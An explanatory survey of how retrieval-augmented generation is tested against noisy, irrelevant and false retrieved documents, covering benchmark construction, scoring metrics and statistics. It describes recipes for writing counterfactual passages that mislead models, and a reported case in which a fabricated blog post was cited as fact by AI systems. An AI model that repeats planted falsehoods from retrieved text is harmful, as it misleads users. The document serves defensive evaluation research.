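# Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Good and Bad Retrieval: Benchmarks, Metrics and a Comparison of Defences

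## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what does it mean for it to be robust?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with a search system to answer questions. The search system looks for documents on the question, and the model reads them before writing the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted to address some familiar weaknesses of language models. On its own, a model answers from what it learned in training, which is hard to revise or extend, and it sometimes writes fluent text that is made up. Documents are easier to manage because an operator can replace them and a reader can inspect them.

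The method depends on the search, though, and searches sometimes return passages that are off the point, unrelated or false. A model that reads such passages can give a worse answer than it would have given with no documents. Robustness is, roughly, resistance to this effect.

### One question through the pipeline

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to cope with bad documents, uses the example question "Which album features the song 'Time' by Pink Floyd?" The correct answer is *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

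Before anyone asks the question, the system needs a corpus, the collection it will search. Researchers often use Wikipedia, cut into short passages. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, split the 6 million articles of a November 2023 copy at blank lines and got 20 million chunks. A "document" in this literature is usually one such chunk, so even a good article on Pink Floyd can yield many documents that don't name the album.

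The retriever is the component that picks documents. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, describe the two main sorts. A sparse retriever, such as the long-established BM25, matches words. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question q and each document d into vectors (lists of numbers), and scores each pair by the dot product of the two:

s(q, d) = q · d

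A higher score means the two texts lie closer together in the vector space. The system ranks the documents by score and passes on the k best, called the top-k. Tu and colleagues set k to 5, and Cao and colleagues use values up to 100. The score doesn't measure whether a document contains the answer or whether that answer is true. A passage that puts "Time" on the wrong album should score about as well as one that names the right album, since the two may differ by only a few words.

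The system then builds a prompt out of an instruction, the k documents and the question. The generator, which is the language model, writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With C for the corpus, R for the retriever and G for the generator, the response r is:

r = G(q, R(q, C))

The 2020 system combined documents differently. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions, and in one version the generator considered each document z separately. The system then weighted each result by the probability that the retriever gave to that document:

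p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(z | question) · p(answer | question, z), summed over the top-k documents

The simplest current design skips all this and pastes the documents into the prompt one after another. This is plain RAG, which papers often call "Vanilla RAG". The prompts used by Tu and colleagues label the passages "Doc 1", "Doc 2" and so on but give no scores, so the generator has to weight them based on their text alone.

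### Good documents and three kinds of bad ones

A gold document contains the evidence for the correct answer. Tu and colleagues sort the defective documents into three kinds:

| Kind | What it contains | Example for the Pink Floyd question |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The evidence for the correct answer | A passage that places "Time" on *The Dark Side of the Moon* |
| Noisy | Material on the topic, without the answer | A general overview of Pink Floyd |
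| Irrelevant | Material unrelated to the question | A passage introducing the band Nirvana |
| Counterfactual | A false answer, stated as fact | A passage that places "Time" on *Wish You Were Here* |

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they look in a table. The Nirvana passage is about a rock band, so a stricter reader might call it noisy. Noisy documents also vary a lot in how likely they are to mislead a model. The overview of Pink Floyd may not mention any album. Cuconasu and colleagues, however, describe a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse that retrieves a passage on the colour of Joséphine's. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature that retrieves reports on the 2021 prize. Every sentence in such a passage can be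 true, yet the passage still offers a wrong answer of the right type, such as a colour or a laureate's name.

The labels also vary from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues use "noisy" as the table does. Cuconasu and colleagues call noisy documents "distracting" and irrelevant ones "random". *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) distinguishes "relevant retrieval noise", "irrelevant retrieval noise" and a counterfactual kind. *NOVA* (2026), which studies the confidence that models express in their answers, still uses the three-way split.

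Counterfactual documents are easy to produce outside the laboratory. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* covers a February 2026 test in which a technology reporter published a blog post naming himself the world's best hot-dog-eating tech reporter, based on an event that never took place. Within 24 hours, leading AI systems were citing the post as fact.

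Researchers measure how bad a set of documents is by its noise ratio, the share of the documents given to the generator that are defective. If two of five documents are defective, the ratio is 0.4. Papers define noise differently, so the same ratio can describe quite different conditions. Chen and colleagues count on-topic documents that don't contain the answer, whereas *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) counts randomly sampled irrelevant ones.

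Tu and colleagues instead set a replacement probability, τ, which is the chance that they swap a retrieved document for a defective one. With τ = 0.4 and five documents, they swap an average of two per question, but if the swaps are independent, about 8% of questions keep all five originals. At a noise ratio of 0, every document in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues contains the answer, whereas at τ = 0 the generator gets whatever the retriever returned, including any flawed documents.

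### When the documents and the training disagree

A RAG system has two sources of knowledge, the documents and what the model retains from training. Asking the question without documents measures the second source alone. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this "closed-book question answering", after exams in which students must rely on memory. Papers on RAG often label the same condition "No RAG".

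When retrieved documents conflict with what a model learned in training, the system should often follow the documents. Lewis and colleagues tested one system on 82 positions, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked it who held each position, changing only the copy of Wikipedia it searched. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. The system followed its documents, as it should when users want up-to-date answers.

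Suppose one model learned in training that "Time" is on *The Dark Side of the Moon* and reads a passage that says it is on *Wish You Were Here*. Another learned the name of a former president and reads the name of the new one. In both cases, a fluent text contradicts the model's memory. The first model should distrust the text and the second should distrust its memory, but the prompt may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports this problem in a test of how models take up corrections. When an update named the question it applied to, the model adopted a false value nearly as readily as a true one.

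Recent models strongly favour the text they are given over their own knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Deferring to the text is reasonable for the questions about obscure works, but four of the five models tested did so almost as often on well-known facts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 answered before seeing the sentence, their rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Older studies disagree about how readily models accept false text, and Jeripity Venkata attributes much of this disagreement to the quality of that text. Swapping one name in a real passage leaves traces of the original that a model can detect, whereas a passage written from scratch around the false answer has no such traces.

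A model has some weak clues about which documents are reliable, such as their origin. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places. They found that models prefer information from a government or newspaper to information from a private person or social media account, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. Origin also doesn't help distinguish between passages when they all come from Wikipedia.

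Instructions only partly control whether a model relies on a retrieved passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage implausibly contradicted it, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The passage's influence therefore depends on its plausibility, which gives little protection against a plausible falsehood. When told to rely only on the passage, the same model lost about 31 points if the passage was implausible.

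It is also not entirely clear what the model should do. One of the prompts in *RbFT* begins "Answer the question based on the given document." A model that replies *Wish You Were Here* based on the counterfactual passage has followed this instruction literally, but its answer still counts as wrong on a test of factual accuracy.

### A definition, and where it runs out

The usual definition of robustness comes from Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. Retrieved documents should improve the model's performance when they are relevant and should not hurt it when they are irrelevant. "Irrelevant" here includes much of what the table above calls noisy. In the paper's opening example, Llama-2-13B is asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. It answers correctly without retrieval, but incorrectly when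 given a passage about an actor whose first name is Jason and who is known for playing a character called Cooper.

Both parts are necessary because either is trivial to satisfy alone. A model can avoid any harm from bad documents by ignoring all documents, and can do very well on gold documents by copying whatever it reads.

The natural baseline for "improve" and "hurt" is the same model's closed-book answer. Cao and colleagues call a model robust if it performs at least as well with documents as without them. Allowing equal performance is sensible, since no document can improve an answer that was already right. They also ask that adding more documents should not lower performance and that the order of the documents should not matter.

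Robustness measured against this reference point is different from accuracy. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of questions correctly with no documents. If it still scores 30% when given only irrelevant documents, it is fully robust, even though it gets most of the questions wrong. A model that knows more can lose more accuracy from bad retrieval, so raw scores under bad retrieval must be compared with closed-book scores to show how much damage the documents did.

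The definition does not properly handle false documents. A counterfactual passage is relevant because it is on topic and answers the question, even though the answer is false. The first part of the definition therefore wrongly implies that the passage should help, and the second part does not cover it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, point out that methods for using only relevant documents miss this case for the same reason. They propose a different goal, "situated faithfulness", which means giving the correct answer whether the document is right or wrong.

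If the only document is false, the correct answer has to come from the model's memory, so closed-book accuracy sets a ceiling. The model in the example can reach at most 30% on false documents, which averages to 65% with a perfect score on true ones. The actual ceiling is probably a little higher, because related text may help a model recall something it could not produce unprompted, as Tu and colleagues suggest. The ceiling no longer applies when the model is also given a gold document.

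Questions that the system should decline are harder to fit into a definition of robustness. When no retrieved document contains the answer, Chen and colleagues want the model to reply that the information is insufficient, an ability they call negative rejection. The prompt of Cuconasu and colleagues also gives the model a set phrase for this case. Yoran and colleagues instead have the model fall back on its closed-book answer when their filter finds that the documents do not support the answer, so the same input can call for opposite behaviour. Chen and colleagues reduce this conflict by building their questions from recent news, so that the model has little to remember and a refusal is the honest reply.

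In other cases, the right behaviour depends on the use. An assistant answering questions about a shop's refund policy should not guess from general knowledge, but one answering quiz questions should. Comparing a system's answer only with the model's closed-book answer treats every use like a quiz. A refusal counts as damage if the model would have been right without retrieval, and a confident error counts as harmless if the model would have been wrong anyway.

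### Three families of defence

Prompting changes the instructions or the steps but leaves the model and the documents as they are, for instance by having the model write its own answer before it reads any documents. Filtering adds a checker that judges the documents and discards, trims or overrules the ones that look useless. Fine-tuning trains the generator further on questions paired with good and bad documents, so that it learns to answer correctly despite the bad ones.

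## How is robustness turned into a number?

Researchers measure robustness by scoring each answer, usually against a reference answer supplied with the dataset, and then comparing the scores under different conditions, such as good and bad retrieval. Choices at either step can change which system ranks highest.

### Scoring one answer

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals the reference string and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, then:

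F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the Pink Floyd question, the reference is "The Dark Side of the Moon". The answer "The song is on The Dark Side of the Moon" has an EM of 0. Its ten words include all six words of the reference, so P is 0.6, R is 1 and F1 is 0.75. The wrong answer "The Dark Side of the Sun" shares five of its six words with the reference and has a higher F1, 0.83.

Correctness avoids this problem because a language model, the judge, decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. *ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models to cope with noisy retrieval, uses GPT-5 to score each answer from 0 to 5 and rescales the score to run from 0 to 1. A moderately correct answer gets a 3, which becomes 0.6, so an average of 60% could mean that 60% of the answers were fully right and the rest scored 0, or that all of them were moderately right.

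*Judge's Verdict* (2025) prompts the judge twice, with the answer and the reference in opposite orders, and averages the two scores, in case the judge favours whichever text comes first. Cao and colleagues save money by first checking whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer, and they ask three judge models to vote only if it doesn't. This check would accept "It is not on The Dark Side of the Moon" when the reference is "The Dark Side of the Moon", though such answers are probably rare.

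### When the scores disagree

The choice between these scores can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues compare plain RAG with Chain-of-Note, a defence in which the model writes a note on each document before it answers. These are their averages over three datasets for Qwen-3-1.7B, in percent:

| Method | Correctness | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 38.90 | 39.27 | 31.37 |
| Chain-of-Note | 49.16 | 16.05 | 9.04 |

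Chain-of-Note scores 10 points higher on correctness but 22 points lower on EM. The paper does not explain why, but the likely reason is that Chain-of-Note produces long answers. Extra words rule out an exact match and lower F1, but a judge can still find the right answer. Correctness and EM also rank the methods in opposite order on the other two Qwen models, although the EM difference on the smallest is only 0.13 points, effectively a tie. On the two Llama models, Chain-of-Note scores lower on every metric.

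*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal between two models from the same company. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, Mistral 7B beats the larger Mixtral 8x7B on EM, 14.8% to 7.1%. With the paper's preferred judge, Mixtral leads, 84.6% to 75.5%.

Published EM and F1 scores can be checked against each other. An answer that matches exactly has an F1 of 1, so average F1 can't be lower than average EM. A few entries in *ARMOR* break this rule. For example, the paper's own method has an F1 of 54.86 and an EM of 58.00 on HotpotQA with Qwen-3-1.7B. At least one of these numbers is wrong, unless the paper computes the scores in an unusual way.

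### How far judge models agree with people

Judge models match human verdicts much better than string comparison does. Ho and colleagues marked 1,288 answers from eight models by hand and correlated the marks with each score. The correlation was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. A much smaller judge, Mistral 7B, reached 0.65. The EM figure may be too low, because none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched exactly, although the same model scored 61% on one of the four datasets the sample came from.

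Agreement is highest on short factual answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge and a human annotator gave the same label 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of question. For other material, the raw agreement rate can mislead, because two graders who both accept most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

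A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *ListQA* (2026), where each answer is a list, the judge and people agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, for a κ of 0.79. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which uses legal questions, they agreed on 88.3% of answers, which works out to a κ of about 0.74. When they disagreed there, it was mostly because the judge rejected an answer that people accepted. People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%, partly because the judge rejected answers that were right but not specific enough.

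Judges can also be too lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge gave an average of 1.44 for correctness and the human raters gave 1.24. Agreement between the judge and the human raters was low (κ = 0.14), so the judge was close to useless for telling which individual answers were good.

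Some papers check their judges less directly. Wang and colleagues compare only the average scores from GPT-5 and from people, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Cao and colleagues report that their three judges agreed with one another 91.8% of the time. That suggests the judges are consistent, but judges that make the same mistakes would also agree.

A judge that is equally strict with every system does not change the ranking, but one that is more reliable on some systems' answers than on others' can distort it. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best judge's correlation with human judgements was 0.95 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 on answers from Mixtral, the model that rose when the judge replaced EM. They found no sign that judges favour answers from their own model.

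### Scoring refusals

The rejection rate is the share of questions the system declines to answer. A high rate is good when the documents lack the answer and bad when they contain it. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) calls the second case over-abstention and counts it separately.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) uses a judge model to look for an explicit statement that the system cannot answer from the context, or an admission that its knowledge is limited. *RefusalBench* (2025) instructs the tested model to refuse by replying only with a code for the specific defect in the passages, so a program can check the refusal.

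A refusal test should also separate the ways a system can fail to refuse. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removes the supporting passages and sorts the responses into refusals, hallucinations (wrong answers without support) and "gold leaks" (right answers despite the missing evidence). On one dataset, 91.3% of the baseline system's responses were refusals, 5.0% were hallucinations and 3.8% were gold leaks.

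*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports exact match only among the questions that a model answers. A system can raise this score by declining everything difficult, so it needs to appear next to coverage, the share of questions answered. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, vary how readily their system declines and report both numbers. The last three columns follow from the first two:

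| Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Right, of all questions | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% |
| 80% | 62.0% | 49.6% | 30.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 50% |

Which row is best depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, make the cost explicit:

Q = share right − k × share wrong

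A refusal scores 0, and a wrong answer loses k times as many points as a correct answer gains. If the system is right with probability p, answering is expected to score at least as well as refusing only when p is at least k/(k + 1). The chosen value of k is 4, so a system should answer when it is at least 80% sure. Plain accuracy is the case k = 0, in which guessing never lowers the score. In the table above, answering every question scores best at k = 0, but at k = 1 the three rows score 5, 19 and 28 points, and declining half the questions scores best.

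Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial RAG products. Google's had the highest plain accuracy, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's had the highest Q, 0.862 against 0.793. The lead on Q narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the lead comes from 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, where even a true answer counted as an error. The third product, which belongs to the authors' own company, came last on both scores.

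These scores all treat a question as a single unit. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests questions that the documents only partly cover, where a good response answers the covered part and declines the rest.

### Curves and drops

To see how bad documents affect a system, researchers can plot its accuracy against the noise ratio. Wang and colleagues fix the number of documents at five and raise the ratio from 0% to 100%. The system would do better with no documents wherever its accuracy curve falls below a horizontal line drawn at its closed-book score.

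Many papers reduce the comparison to a single number, the drop:

drop = accuracy under clean conditions − accuracy under perturbed conditions

Tests of deliberate attacks often instead report the attack success rate, the share of questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted.

A small drop can mean that the system had little accuracy to lose. Liu and colleagues perturb the questions, for example by adding a false premise, but the arithmetic is the same as for documents. With the word-matching retriever BM25, accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, a drop of 4.4 points. With a reranker (a second model that re-sorts the retrieved documents) that they had trained on perturbed questions, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 48.0%, a drop of 6.3 points. BM25 looks more robust by this measure, yet the reranker is far more accurate even on perturbed questions. Dividing each drop by the accuracy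 on unperturbed questions reverses the order, since BM25 lost 13.6% of its accuracy and the reranker 11.6%.

### The no-degradation rate and its floor

A drop in average accuracy also hides exchanges, in which documents fix some answers and spoil others. The no-degradation rate (NDR) of Cao and colleagues compares answers question by question. Let f(q, k, o) be the score on question q with k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) the closed-book score. Then:

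NDR = share of all combinations (q, k, o) for which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

They use six values of k and three orders, so each question gives 18 comparisons for each retriever.

With right-or-wrong scoring, a comparison fails in only one case: the closed-book answer was right and the answer with documents was wrong. Take an invented model and 1,000 questions, with one comparison per question:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
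|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 240 | 60 |
| Wrong closed-book | 350 | 350 |

The documents raise accuracy from 30% to 59%. NDR is 94%, because the model does worse on 60 of the 1,000 questions when it has the documents. But it answers only 300 questions correctly without them, so the documents make it get a fifth of those wrong.

In general, if a is closed-book accuracy and L is the share of known answers that the model loses:

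NDR = 1 − a × L

Since L cannot exceed 1, NDR cannot fall below 1 − a. This floor makes weak models look safe:

| Closed-book accuracy | Lowest possible NDR | NDR if the model loses a fifth of what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 84% |

The three models in the last column are equally fragile, yet their NDRs differ by up to 14 points. A reader who knows the closed-book accuracy, a, can correct for this by computing L = (1 − NDR) / a. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same quantity directly. It splits the questions by whether the model answered correctly without retrieval and reports accuracy on each group.

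NDR also ignores gains. If the 350 newly right answers in the example had stayed wrong, NDR would still be 94%. That is reasonable for a measure of safety, but it means NDR alone cannot show whether retrieval is worth having.

### Document count, document order and a combined score

Retrieval size robustness (RSR) tests whether more documents ever make an answer worse. For each size after the smallest, the system passes if its score is at least as good as at every smaller size:

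RSR = share of combinations (q, k, o), leaving out the smallest k, for which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every smaller size j

Suppose a model is right with 5 documents, wrong with 10, and right again with 25, 50, 75 and 100. It passes four of the five checks. If it is right with 5 documents and wrong at every larger size, it fails all five, because once it has been right, every wrong answer at a larger size counts as a failure. Cao and colleagues also tried a softer version that measures the overall trend, and it ranked the models in the same order.

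Retrieval order robustness (ROR) tests whether the arrangement of the documents matters. With σ for the standard deviation of the scores across different orders of the same documents:

ROR = average of (1 − 2σ) over all questions and sizes

The factor of 2 is there because the standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5. With right-or-wrong scoring and three orders, only two values are possible for each question and size. The value is 1 if all three answers are right or all three are wrong, and 0.06 if one differs from the other two (σ = 0.47).

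A model that is always wrong gets a perfect score on all three measures. Its answers with documents are never worse than its closed-book answers, since both score 0. They do not get worse as documents are added, and they do not vary with order. Cao and colleagues point this out themselves and propose performance-weighted robustness (PWR) to deal with it:

PWR = (NDR × RSR × ROR)^(1/3) × average accuracy with documents

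The model that is always wrong now scores 0. If the model in the example had an RSR of 80% and an ROR of 90%, its combined robustness would be 0.88 and its PWR 0.52. PWR works as a guide to choosing a model but is a poor measure of robustness, because it depends mostly on accuracy. Every model that Cao and colleagues tested scored above 75% on each of the three measures, so the robustness factor varied much less than it could have.

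Any weakness in the answer score carries over to these formulas. For long answers, Cao and colleagues use ROUGE-2 recall, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the answer. With such a graded score, the lower bound on NDR no longer holds, and a change of wording that lowers the score slightly counts as a full failure. For 50 of the long-answer questions, they replaced ROUGE with judge models that counted the facts each answer covered. The rank correlations between the model rankings under the two scores were 0.79, 0.59 and 0.45 for the three measures, so the rankings changed considerably.

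### Uncertainty and the influence of single documents

Bad documents can make a model less sure of an answer without changing it. Nguyen and colleagues measure this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. They turn each question into multiple choice, so that the model assigns a probability to every option. In the simpler of their two versions, an option's "nonconformity" score is 1 minus its probability. They compute this score for the correct option on a separate set of n calibration questions, then choose a threshold so that about 1 − α of the scores fall below it (the quantile at ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / n). For a new question, the prediction set contains every option that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α,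 and a larger set means more uncertainty.

Set size can distinguish between systems with similar accuracy. On DialFact, a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% with plain RAG and 71% with REPLUG, a method that runs the model on each document separately and combines the probabilities. The average set had 2.05 options with plain RAG and 2.69 with REPLUG, more than the 2.55 without retrieval. When Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones, most methods became less accurate and less certain on two of three datasets. The exception was a programming dataset on which the model already scored 88% without retrieval. Choosing among given options is easier than writing an answer, so set sizes may not carry over to ordinary use.

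Measures of a whole set of documents do not show which document did the damage. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, change one document at a time and rerun the question:

influence = score with the original documents − score after the change

A positive result from removing a document means that the document was helping, while removing a misleading document should give a negative result. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly with the original documents. Its accuracy fell to 28.5% when Jain and Vedam removed one document and to 27.0% when they replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, but stayed at 58.5% when they duplicated it. These figures show the effect of changing an important document rather than a typical one, because the procedure preferred documents that the model had reported using and that the dataset listed as evidence.

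Testing documents one at a time can also understate how much the model depends on them. In 51 questions with at least two supporting documents, removing either one lowered F1 by about 0.2 on average, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. In 13.7% of these questions, the model succeeded after either removal alone but failed after both.

### Sampling error

Any of these numbers would come out differently on another sample of questions. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is:

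SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 40% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. On the 375 test questions that Wang and colleagues take from MuSiQue, another dataset of multi-step questions, the standard error is 2.5 points. Chain-of-Note's 10-point lead in correctness is well outside this range, but many of the 2- or 3-point differences in this literature are not.

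Comparing two systems on the same questions can make a real difference easier to detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the question-by-question differences along with their standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the average difference by that error to get a z-score, with 1.96 as the conventional threshold for significance. For example, if two defences score 40% and 43% on 1,000 questions, treating the results as separate samples gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference and a z-score of 1.4, which is weak evidence. If the two defences disagree on only 10% of the questions, the paired standard error is 1.0 point and the z-score is 3.0. Readers can't calculate the paired error from a paper that publishes only averages.

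Robustness scores based only on known answers are noisier because they use fewer questions. In the example above, the NDR of 94% has a standard error of 0.8 points. The share of known answers lost, one fifth, is more informative, but it is based on only 300 questions and has a standard error of 2.3 points. The 30-point loss that Jain and Vedam measured on 200 questions after removing a document has a 95% interval from 22.5 to 37.5 points.

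The simple formula also understates uncertainty, because it covers only the choice of questions, not randomness in the model's answers or errors by the judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one, so the 18 comparisons Cao and colleagues made per question are much less informative than 18 separate questions. Do Rosario and colleagues asked each of their 18 unanswerable questions three times and found that OpenAI's product answered 22% of the time, with an interval from 13% to 35%. They computed that interval as if they had 54 independent trials, so the correct interval is probably wider.

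## How do benchmarks plant bad documents, and what have they found?

In most robustness benchmarks, researchers make or choose the bad documents themselves, so they know which documents are defective and can vary their number and kind. But the results depend heavily on how researchers make or choose these documents.

### Making a bad document

Tu and colleagues start by retrieving the 100 best-matching Wikipedia passages for each question. The top five are the originals, and defective documents take their places. There is one recipe for each kind:

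- **Noisy:** pick a passage at random from low in the ranking, for example below rank 50.
- **Irrelevant:** pick a passage at random from the whole corpus.
- **Counterfactual:** give a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the question, the correct answer and the original passages, and have it invent a wrong answer of the same type, such as another album. Then have it rewrite each original passage, replacing everything related to the correct answer with the wrong one.

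The recipe does not include a check on the documents it produces. A passage ranked 60th may still contain the answer, especially if the subject is famous. If the original passage never mentioned the correct answer, the model has nothing to replace. Either problem would make the planted documents less harmful than their labels suggest.

Other groups check their bad documents more thoroughly. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes noisy passages from the paragraphs around the gold passage on the same Wikipedia page, and GPT-4 confirms that each one is accurate and does not reveal the answer. Its irrelevant passages come from pages for a different question. For single-step questions, GPT-4 makes counterfactual passages by swapping the answer for a wrong one of the same kind and restructuring the sentences, and two people check that the swap worked. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's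 Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT to write new evidence for a false answer and a second model to verify that the passage supports it. Chen and colleagues changed the answers in retrieved documents by hand.

Jeripity Venkata described traces in passages with a swapped name, so results from hand-edited passages and freshly written ones are not directly comparable.

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes noisy documents by deleting only the words or sentence in the gold passage that contain the answer, so the result looks almost exactly like good evidence.

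### Replacing documents and adding them

Tu and colleagues replace each original with probability τ. With five documents and τ = 0.4, the chance of replacing exactly j of them is:

P(j) = C(5, j) × 0.4^j × 0.6^(5 − j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j documents out of five.

| Documents replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 7.8% | 25.9% | 34.6% | 23.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% |

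The answer's survival matters most. If m of the original documents contain it, at least one of those survives with probability 1 − 0.4^m, which is 60% for one document, 84% for two and 94% for three. So τ = 0.4 is a harsh test when only one retrieved document contains the answer, but a mild one when several do. If a question needs two facts, each found only in its own document, both survive only 36% of the time.

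Replacement also makes a fall in accuracy harder to explain, because it adds a bad document and removes a possibly good one. Wu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the gold document and adding defective ones, so any fall comes from the additions or the longer prompt. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both replace documents, but they choose the exact number and make sure that the remaining documents are gold.

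### The questions underneath

Most of these tests use questions from older datasets. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA contains quiz questions. One passage is usually enough to answer either kind. Questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue take several steps to answer, and those in MuSiQue are single-step questions chained together.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish multi-step questions that spell out their steps, as in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, from those that leave the steps unstated, as in StrategyQA. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", for example, a reader has to realise that the relevant facts are when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented.

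Models may have memorised the answers to questions in established datasets. Most of these datasets are built from Wikipedia, which models are trained on, and the questions have been online for years. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B scored 54.8% on questions from Natural Questions without any documents. A model that has memorised an answer can appear to resist bad documents, or to read good ones well, without doing much of either. Zhang and colleagues keep some of their test questions private, but this gives limited protection when the questions come from public datasets.

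One solution is to write new questions. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions from recent news articles, then used Google to find documents. But such questions don't stay new. When Wu and colleagues gave them to Llama-3-8B a year later, without documents and with four answer options, it got 47% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Zeng and colleagues automated the process so that they can repeat it as new documents come out. They use company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing grants. GPT-4.1 extracts facts from these in the form "entity, relation, entity", and a program links facts that share an entity. A model then turns single or linked facts into questions. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scores the results for clarity and correctness, and the pipeline drops the weak ones. The pipeline produced 48,322 questions.

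Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, have a model write a document with a placeholder where the answer should be, and then fill the gap with a value of the right type. A document about a performance by Mozart might give one date in the first run and another in the second, and the correct answer is whichever date the document gives. A model can't have learned that answer in training, so the test separates reading from memory. The main experiments use three values per question and average the scores. For about 30% of the questions, Qwen2.5 models answered correctly with some values and incorrectly with others, although nothing else in the documents had changed, so a test with a single value would have misjudged the models on those questions.

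Most of the values this method fills in are presumably false in the real world, so its gold documents would count as counterfactual in other benchmarks. A model that always follows the documents it is given could do very well on placeholders and fail every test of resistance to false information.

### Five benchmarks and their vocabularies

| Benchmark | Questions | Noisy | Irrelevant | Counterfactual |
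|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (Chen and colleagues) | 1,000, half English and half Chinese | "noisy" | none | "counterfactual" |
| NoiserBench (Wu and colleagues) | Up to 500 from each of eight datasets | "supportive" | "semantic" | "counterfactual" |
| Magic Mushroom (Zhang and colleagues) | 7,468 single-step, 3,925 multi-step | "inconsequential" | "irrelevant" | "distracting" |
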